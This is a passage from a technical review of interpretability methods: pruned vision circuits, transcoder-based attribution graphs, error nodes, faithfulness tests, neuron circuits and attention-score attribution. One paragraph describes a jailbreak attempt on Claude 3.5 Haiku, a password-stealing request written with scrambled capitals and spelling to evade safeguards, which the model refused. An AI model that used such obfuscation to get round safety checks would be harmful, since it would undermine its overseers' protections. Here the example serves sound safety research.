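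The unit's activation, measured before any threshold, was negative for corners of every size and rotation, even though a right-angled corner touches an arc of the same size at its two ends and so might be expected to excite the unit a little. Subcircuits pruned for particular corners preserved this inhibition, and two of them again shared less than a tenth of their kernels. The unit thus has connections that make it respond to circles and others that stop it from responding to squares.

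A circuit built only from images that excite a feature can miss the kernels that inhibit it. For example, a kernel that inhibits a circle feature may read from a unit active only for corners. That unit is inactive on a picture of an arc, so the kernel's ActGrad score there is zero and pruning removes it. The pruned circuit would reproduce the response to circles very well but might also respond to squares, and tests on exciting images alone would not reveal the missing inhibition.

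### What a high correlation leaves untested

Correlation ignores scale. Suppose a feature's activations on four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the circuit's are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is exactly 1. Hamblin and colleagues accept this because a researcher can easily recover the original numbers from the circuit's. The later layers of the network don't make this correction, so a later unit that fires only when the feature exceeds 2.5 would respond to two of these images in the full network and to none in the circuit. The measure also ignores the correlation's sign, so a circuit that reversed every response would also score 1. The objective itself, which adds up absolute differences, would penalise both errors, and the experiments on terriers and metal cylinders used a measure of that kind.

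Rare inputs have almost no effect on the result either. Suppose a circuit matches a feature on 1,999 of 2,000 images, but on the last one misses an extra response five times the feature's standard deviation. The correlation would still be about 0.994. An input that occurs once in 10,000 images will probably not be in the sample. Hamblin and colleagues also measured the correlation on the same 2,000 images they had used to choose the kernels. Since they did no retraining, the method had little room to overfit, but a fresh set of images would have been a better test. A circuit tested this way could lose rare secondary responses, like those Olah and colleagues could not exclude for curve detectors, without anyone noticing.

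Two methods from 2026 replace some of this sampling with proofs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the choice of images with randomized smoothing, which repeats a decision on many randomly altered versions of an input and keeps the most common answer. Here the input is the image set, and the decision is whether a component belongs to the circuit. The method guarantees that the decision will not change if someone edits the image set within a stated limit. The guarantee doesn't extend to images far outside that limit, so a circuit can be stable and still lack an inhibitory part that none of the images activate.

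*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a test's result can depend on the values given to the parts outside the circuit. A circuit can pass with one kind of ablation, such as the zeros that Hamblin and colleagues use, and fail with another. The paper's method uses formal verification to prove that a circuit stays within a set tolerance of the full network for every value the outside parts could take over a continuous range of inputs. A correlation on sampled images cannot guarantee this, though the proof covers only the range that the researcher specifies.

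Neither correlation nor these guarantees can show that the network itself relies on the pruned route. Any set of kernels that reproduces the activations satisfies the objective, and details of the recipe can change which set is selected. In one variant, Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer before ranking them. With 10% of the kernels kept, the original recipe retained almost all of the first layer and the rescaled version only 35 to 60% of it, so the two recipes produce quite different circuits for the same feature. Rescaling improved the correlation for some features and worsened it for others, so the correlation gives no general reason to prefer either recipe.

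A pruned network also runs in a state that the full network never enters, because everything outside the circuit is silent. Later work at Harvard shows that this can have a large effect. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) applied the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each image category, and measured how well each circuit could stand in for the original unit. Circuits needed a median of 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. With about 13% left, the median circuit scored 188% of the full network's level.

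A circuit that outperforms the network it came from is not a faithful copy of it. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between pathways, and that pruning removes the competitors. If so, the circuit shows how a category's pathway behaves without opposition, because the deleted connections include those that inhibit it on real photographs.

In a follow-up, *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) pruned positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance. Their circuits needed 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full version. This gain in accuracy over the full network was much smaller than in the earlier study, but the two studies measured it differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. The circuits kept about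 93% of the weights in the first layer and 5.2% in the sixth, where the median connection appeared in only 3 of the 1,000 circuits. The early layers are thus mostly shared across categories, and a circuit for one category becomes distinctive only near the end of the network.

Another remedy is to keep the rest of the network active. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) give each connection outside the circuit the value it has on an edited photograph, in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. The circuit then receives ordinary activity that carries no information about the object. However, their circuits explain how a model recognises a whole class, and the researchers did not measure the activation of a particular feature inside the model.

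### Feature circuits in vision transformers

Most recent vision models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way of finding circuits in them. The method represents the activations in each layer's residual stream with the features of a sparse autoencoder, then scores the connections by multiplying gradients by how far each feature's activation is from its median. The target is usually the model's score for the correct class, but the same procedure can explain a single feature if that feature's activation is the target.

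For a feature that detects the upper half of a curve, the procedure found a circuit much like the one in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and lines and simple curves together feed the final feature. Because the two architectures are so different, the resemblance supports the idea that the curve circuit reflects the problem more than the design of one network. However, it is a weaker test of the circuit than a rebuilt network, since researchers who expect lines to turn into curves might easily recognise that pattern.

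The measurements on whole classes are more informative because they test separately whether a circuit reproduces the model's output and whether its features influence one another, which a single score usually combines. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the circuits for one model reproduced 94% of the score for the correct class, averaged over circuits of different sizes. To test the links between features, the researchers removed a circuit's features in one layer and measured how far the activations of its later features fell. The average fall was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen circuits.

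On average, the later features kept almost half of their activation after the features that were supposed to explain them were removed. This remaining activation came from elsewhere, such as features outside the circuit or the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. A circuit can therefore account for nearly all of the class score but only about half of what drives the features inside it.

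A circuit can also be tested by removing it from the full model. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing the circuits for the concepts in an image lowered the accuracy of three transformers by an average of 33.9 percentage points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.8 points. The drop shows that the units in those circuits matter for the label, but it doesn't measure how much of any one feature's activation the circuit explains.

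## Attribution graphs and the part they cannot explain

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing circuits in language models and applies it to two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token on one prompt. The graph includes the unexplained part of a feature's activation as an input of known size.

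In the running example, the research model is given the name of a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph is meant to show which features led to that answer and how they influenced one another.

### Building a model that people can trace

The MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing. Each one passes its input through thousands of neurons with a nonlinear step, so a feature's effect on later features depends on everything else those neurons receive. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to produce nearly the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, using many features of which only a few are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations at one point in the network, a transcoder imitates the computation between two points, so researchers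 can follow a feature's influence through the layer.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the estimated MLP output of that layer and of every later one. For the third layer, the calculation is

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃ x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃ a₁ + D₂₃ a₂ + D₃₃ a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, a₃ is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ₃ is the estimate of the MLP layer's output. E₃ and the Ds are the transcoder's learned weights, and D₁₃ determines how first-layer features contribute to the third layer's output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimated and true MLP outputs, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

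The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

The simplest way to use a transcoder is to replace all the MLP layers with it and run the resulting model, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. They compared its most likely next token with the original model's on text where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even with the largest transcoder for the research model, the two agreed only half the time. Errors build up because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

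To explain a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects the errors:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention patterns and its normalisation denominators. (Before a layer uses the residual stream, the model divides it by a measure of its overall size. The denominator is that measure.)
2. They replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's features.
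3. They freeze the attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values.
4. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, as a fixed list of numbers.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, make the same substitutions in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and point out that none of them changes the output on the chosen input. The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output score exactly. This match doesn't measure the transcoder's quality, because the corrections make up for its errors, however large. Even a transcoder that output only zeros would match, because the corrections would supply the whole output of every MLP layer.

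### Edges that add up to an activation

With the nonlinear steps either replaced or frozen, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is how much t's total rises per unit of s's activation on this prompt. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a single number. It sums the contributions of all the direct routes from s to t, which run along the residual stream and through attention heads with their patterns frozen. Routes through other features appear in the graph as paths of several edges.

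Mazur and colleagues show that the edges into a feature add up exactly to its total before the threshold, apart from a constant, mostly biases, that they set aside. A diagram of the three strongest weights into a car detector, by contrast, leaves out the weaker inputs.

Some of these edges come from error nodes, which are the corrections from step 4. The others come from features and the tokens of the prompt. Error nodes let the graph show the size of a part of U, in the sum D + U + b, that would otherwise be invisible. But they have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show what caused that part.

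Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has a threshold of 2.5 and receives 1.5 from one feature, 0.9 from another and 0.3 from error nodes. Its total is 2.7, so it fires with that activation. The error nodes supply only 11% of the total, but without them the total would be 2.4 and the feature would output zero. A researcher can see this from the graph but cannot find out which words in the prompt were responsible for the error nodes' contribution.

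### The acronym graph

The graph for "DAG" has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for a word excite features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These in turn excite a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole, partly through an intermediate "say DA_" feature. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym and to an N at the start of one, raise the score for "DAG" directly.

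Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to it in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter, D, matters, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into one box, which they call a supernode. They group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

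They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Setting the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features to the opposite of their usual values lowered the activation of "say DA_", as expected from the graph. Doing the same to "say _A" barely affected the answer until they used five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to group size, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six.

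The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

### Scoring the unexplained share

Error nodes sometimes dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and spelling to get past its safeguards. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Jailbreaks tend to be unlike the text the transcoder learned from, as this prompt was, so the method may work worst on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

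Two scores measure how far a graph depends on error nodes. Both start by ignoring the signs of the edges and rescaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, define the scores for a chosen set of features, which may be all of them:

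- The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that come from explained sources, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that flows entirely through the chosen features.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a word in the prompt and half from another error node. The only fully explained path has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score is a weighted average of the explained share of each node's input. The output's share is 0.8 with a weight of 1, and the feature's is 0.5 with a weight of 0.8, so the score is (0.8 + 0.4) / 1.8, or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for paths that start at an error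 node and then pass through known features, while replacement gives none.

For the 10-million-feature transcoder on the research model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. They link these figures to the graph of one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". A replacement score of 0.61 means 39% of the influence on the answer can be traced back only as far as an error node.

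Single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 for completeness, nearly the same as the cross-layer transcoder, but their replacement score of 0.37 is much lower, probably because their paths are longer. The average path was 2.3 edges long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. If every step kept 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps would leave about 0.60, and 3.7 steps at 78% would leave about 0.40. This rough arithmetic suggests that the cross-layer transcoder gets much of its advantage from having fewer steps, since it explains each step only slightly better.

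Both scores ignore the signs of contributions, so 0.61 is not the fraction of the output score that the features produce. Two error nodes that contribute +2 and −2 to a feature cancel in the model but count as 4 units of unexplained input in the scores. A small error contribution counts for very little, even when it pushes a feature over its threshold, as in the example with 2.7.

### What pruning costs

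A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and by default keep the smallest set that accounts for about 80% of that influence. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

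The features that pruning removes count as errors in the scores, which makes its cost visible. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a second acronym prompt:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes more than three quarters of it and lowers the score by 0.17. Cutting it further to 27 nodes lowers the score by another 0.12. The features removed last each have the most influence, so a graph small enough to take in at a glance leaves much of the input to important nodes unexplained.

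The diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues print are simpler still, with a few boxes that the researchers selected from the pruned graph. They deliberately don't score these diagrams because the diagrams often leave out necessary but boring parts, such as features that respond to the prompt being a maths problem. That is a sensible way to present a finding, but readers can't tell how much of the model's computation a printed diagram covers.

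Birardi and Paulo estimate how much influence one such diagram misses. It covers a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, answers with "Austin". People assembled the diagram by hand on the website Neuronpedia, using 21 features in five groups. Its completeness is 0.70 and its replacement score is 0.30, so about 70% of the influence from the words to the answer bypasses the chosen features at some point. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups and scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

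The hand-made diagram was still useful for steering the model, despite its low replacement score. Birardi and Paulo took questions about cities in the 49 other states, suppressed the features for the correct state and amplified the features for Texas, to see whether the answer would change to Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 38 of the 49 states with Texas features from the hand-made diagram, 40 with features from the automatic method, and none with random features. (The suppressed features came from the automatic method in both of the first two cases.) They amplified the features strongly, by a factor that started at 20. An intervention that changes the answer in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence that the diagram is complete.

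### Checking the graph against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to the same change. They tested it in two large experiments.

In the first, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, so pairs with more influence in the graph usually showed larger effects. Like the correlation in the pruning tests, this one ignores scale. The researchers compared only the sizes of the effects because the influence measure has no sign, so the experiment did not test whether the graph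 was right about which features excite others and which inhibit them.

In the second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and measured how the residual stream shifted at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two models' shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably from layer to layer. The direction of the shift drifted gradually away from the correct one, but its size could be badly wrong.

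They suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, which dampens the effect, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they made the errors in size worse and may have made the errors in direction slightly worse too.

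The interventions in the case studies are less demanding tests. They keep the attention patterns frozen, so they are almost bound to confirm the direct edges, which the researchers calculated from the same weights. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, so the informative result is whether C falls too. The researchers also usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. Removing features was often not enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers had to push them well below zero. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, even when the graph describes the features' role correctly.

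These results support using a graph to generate hypotheses about what happens within a few layers. They give much less support to a claim about a long chain of features, which needs its own experiment.

### The same activations from a different mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce every activation on its training text and still work differently from the original model. For instance, suppose that in the original model, layer 1 outputs a number equal to the input x, and layer 2 copies layer 1's output. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce this with a single feature that has an activation of x and contributes to both layers:

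original: y₁ = x, y₂ = y₁

transcoder: y₁ = x, y₂ = x

The outputs agree for every x, so the reconstruction error is zero. But if an experimenter sets y₁ to zero, y₂ also becomes zero in the original, while it stays at x in the transcoder. Testing on ordinary text would never reveal this difference, because it appears only when something interferes with y₁.

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible real case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the research model completes with "Denmark". With single-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with Copenhagen features in the first layer, which contribute directly to all the later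 layers. Its graph is easier to read but no longer shows the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other.

Ameisen and colleagues do not establish that the original model contains this loop, but if it does, the cross-layer graph is mechanistically unfaithful and could mislead anyone using it to predict the effect of an intervention. With a loop, suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers should also weaken the later Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph predicts no such effect, because its Copenhagen features are already fixed in the first layer.

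Repeated amplification of this kind may be common. In many models, including the research model, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the normalisation then shrinks whatever earlier layers put there, so later layers have to amplify information again to keep it readable. Single-layer transcoders represent each amplification as another feature, which lengthens the graph and adds places where a missing feature can break the chain. A cross-layer transcoder avoids both problems by merging the amplifications, but its features no longer correspond to the individual steps of the original model.

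### Larger transcoders

Training a larger transcoder is the most direct way to shrink the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features greatly improved both graph scores, but with diminishing returns. They estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,800 hours.

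Larger transcoders also split concepts into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A graph with smaller error nodes can therefore contain more fragments that a person has to group by hand, and the scores do not measure whether those judgements are right.

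Feature labels also leave some activity unexplained, which the scores don't measure. A label is usually too coarse to account for exactly when and how strongly its feature fires. Even in two-digit addition, where the researchers could check every possible input, they at first mislabelled some features. They mistook a feature that detects numbers ending in 6 and 9 being added for one that detects a sum ending in 5.

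The Alignment Forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* argues that newer designs, including cross-layer transcoders, have not improved our understanding of the error term, which might be irreducible. It adds that black-box nodes defeat the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits. This objection seems too strong for a graph like the telephone example, where most of the influence runs through known features, but it fits the scrambled request much better. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna and colleagues take a middle position, warning that a graph may miss important mechanisms when a large part of its influence starts in error nodes.

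### Returning to the model's own neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder only approximates the model. Tracing the model's own neurons instead removes the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues considered this option and found that neurons did considerably worse than transcoder features on their measures, but they had first set all weakly active neurons to zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the minimal comparison would trace the neurons as they are.

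Arora and colleagues ran that kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Earlier studies had traced the outputs of MLP layers, which mix the contributions of many neurons. Tracing the activations of individual neurons instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

They also changed how they assign credit. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, then multiply each activation by its gradient. Llama's neurons need an extra rule because each one multiplies two numbers, g and u. This calculation gives each factor credit for the entire product, which adds up to 2gu. Halving the gradient corrects this, so the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. With this method, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of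 the model's preference for the right verb when every other neuron was held at its average activation. Removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of the preference.

The comparison favors sparse autoencoders, because Arora and colleagues allowed the autoencoder circuits to include the error term whenever it was influential enough. The best neuron circuits were about as small without an error term. The neurons' activations are also exact, because the final tests run on the original model.

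Several sources of unexplained influence remain. Splitting the product gu equally is a convention that makes the credit add up, so an edge between two neurons is still an estimate of what would happen if someone changed one of them. When Arora and colleagues tested the connections as well as the neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges, far too many for a person to read, to account for a little over 80% of the model's preference.

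The researchers' circuit for the Dallas question has the same problem as the printed attribution graphs. The automatic search found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's first choice of answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name capitals of other states. The simplified diagram leaves out the other 234 neurons, which also had high scores.

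Research on what neurons mean helps show how much of such a list people can interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to connect neurons that are far apart. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can interpret them, but a diagram showing only a few would omit many others that support the same answer.

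Written descriptions of neurons also leave some of their behavior unexplained. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and used the descriptions to simulate how strongly each neuron would fire. Replacing a neuron with its simulation reversed 73% of the damage from ablating it, measured against the most that such a replacement could reverse. The other 27% is unexplained, much like an error node, but researchers know which neuron it belongs to and can keep refining the description.

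Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every run, which raised the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for small circuits, because most of the activity they omit seems to matter little on average over ordinary text. That activity could still have a large effect on one feature for one prompt.

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B left 2 to 4% of cases unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. In the same article, Nanda objects that the definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. A looser definition shrinks the unexplained share without changing how well one can predict a neuron's activation, so simulation, which tests that prediction, is more informative.

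## Attention patterns that decide what reaches a feature

Researchers freeze the attention patterns in both attribution graphs and the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, although a feature's input depends on those patterns. Better features and better neuron descriptions do not remove this simplification. A graph can therefore account for a feature's total input on one prompt and still leave out what made that input high.

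### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head determines how much to take from each position and what to take from there. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices, which produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes keys as labels for the positions and values as the information that the head passes on. The query belongs to the position that receives the information. The head compares it with the key at every position j up to that point:

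scoreⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the query. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses the weights to mix the values:

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(scoreᵢ)

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ × vⱼ

The query–key (QK) circuit computes an attention head's weights, which make up its attention pattern. The weights always sum to 1, so a higher score at one position lowers the weight on all the others. The output–value (OV) circuit copies information according to these weights, and its final matrix writes the result into the residual stream.

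Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has a threshold of 2.5 and gets all its input through one head, which can attend to positions A and B. The head would add 4 to the feature's total if it put all its weight on A, and the value at B adds nothing. The query is (2, 1, 0, 0) and A's key is (2, 0, 0, 0), so A's score is 4 / √4, or 2. B's key is (0, 2, 0, 0) on one prompt and (0, 6, 0, 0) on another.

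| B's key | Score of A | Score of B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Feature's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| (0, 6, 0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.1 |

The feature fires on the first prompt but not on the second, although its incoming weights, the query and everything at A are the same in both. A graph for the first prompt would have an edge of 2.9 from A and no edge from B, so it would not show that a change at B could switch the feature off.

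Gradients recover some of this influence. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) assigns credit through the softmax, where each small increase in B's score lowers A's weight in proportion to the product of the two weights. On the first prompt that product is about 0.20, so the feature's total should fall by about 0.8 for each unit added to B's score. Adding two units lowers it by 1.8, fairly close to the predicted 1.6. The estimate is much worse when the head attends almost entirely to one position. With a weight of 0.99 on A, the gradient estimate is that adding 4.6 to B's score would lower the total by about 0.2, but this addition would make the two weights equal and lower the total by almost 2.

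### Two prompts that a frozen graph does not explain

An attribution graph built with frozen attention patterns shows which information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts, and they describe two of them.

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has strong direct edges from features on the earlier word "Sally" to the output. According to the graph, the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, which is easy to guess from the prompt alone.

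Language models often repeat earlier text through induction, a mechanism that takes two attention layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each word to the word after it, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before. A later head, called an induction head, then matches the current word, "Aunt", with that information. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) summarises this second step as finding earlier occurrences of the current state and reading out what followed them. The match on "Aunt" raises the score of "Sally" in the QK circuit, which is how the model picks out that word among all the others, but the graph leaves this circuit out. Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see this omission as a step backwards, since earlier methods had explained induction in small models with only two attention layers.

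The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature that fires on the words after the label "(B)" and from a direct path from the letter itself. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They suspected that the features guide the model's attention to the correct option, but could only speculate about how.

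The same gap affects the image-generator graphs of Mazur and colleagues, where attention also carries information between the prompt and the picture. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise treats attention as a constant in its graphs.

### Crediting pairs of features

The attention score, before the softmax, has a convenient form. It multiplies something at the receiving position by something at the position that the head attends to. If researchers can write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

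score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i on the query side, bⱼ is the activation of feature j on the key side, and wᵢⱼ measures how strongly the head's matrices match the two. When both features are active, a positive wᵢⱼ raises attention and a negative one lowers it. The term has to be attributed to the pair because it is zero unless both features are active.

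The number of terms grows with the square of the number of active features per position. With 100 of them, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions it compares. A 20-token prompt has 210 such comparisons, so a single head produces 2.1 million terms.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split scores this way in a small model that plays the board game Othello. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku and connected it to attribution graphs. They sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

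Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which heads to examine. Information can pass through one head after another, and the number of such routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With 16 heads per layer and five layers, more than a million routes use one head in every layer. To avoid tracing every route, they train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a sum over the heads of one layer, and each head's term, called its head loading, measures its share. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders, so they may be accurate only for inputs very close to the prompt.

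For "Aunt Sally", the method recovers both steps of induction. On the word "Sally", some heads combine query-side features for first names with key-side features for a title before a name, which carries "Aunt" over to "Sally". On the second "Aunt", the heads that bring "Sally" forward give high attention scores to names in general and higher scores to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature only from the keys of about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence for the explanation because the change affected the model only through the attention scores.

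The result for the multiple-choice question was less complete. The heads that carry the answer forward have a general tendency to attend to words with "correct answer" features, and this tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features from option B to option A or C on the key side changed the model's answer. These findings explain the attention step, but Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the "correct answer" features arose on 1945. These features appear to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question, and error nodes hide the inputs from other words.

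In a third case, even the features at both ends of an edge do not explain it. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer leads to similar features on the word "banana", which does not clearly explain why the answers are opposite. The answers differ because of the attention heads. One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, another does so when they clash, and each group copies different information. When Kamath and colleagues replaced a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, which suggests that they perform a fairly general test for whether two things match.

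Kamath and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The pairs explain a score, but the softmax compares scores across positions, so the reason a head attended to one word may be a low score at another position. Their method calculates scores at every position, but a person still has to find the important negative ones. They also leave open how a word's position in the text affects the match, which would matter if a prompt named two aunts. Finally, they label heads by how the heads behave on one prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a tool for examining a head's behavior across a much wider range of text, which makes such labels easier to check.

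### Accounting for the competition between words

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work on the attention weight itself, after the softmax. Their method, ACC++, needs no trained replacement. It starts from one head that attends strongly to one word, and works backwards:

1. It writes the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, such as heads and MLP layers.
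2. It splits each output along the directions that the head's query and key matrices read. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, taking into account the scores of all the competing words.
4. It removes signals one at a time, starting with the largest, and recalculates the weight until it falls below a set threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

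Franco and colleagues then repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals. On a task where the model has to choose the right pronoun, the circuits in Gemma-2-2B averaged 8 components and 7 connections, down from 121 components and 806 connections with the previous version of the method. The previous version approximated the softmax linearly and also chose its signals less precisely, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from handling competition properly. Removing signals in order of size is also a shortcut that may not find the smallest set with the same effect.

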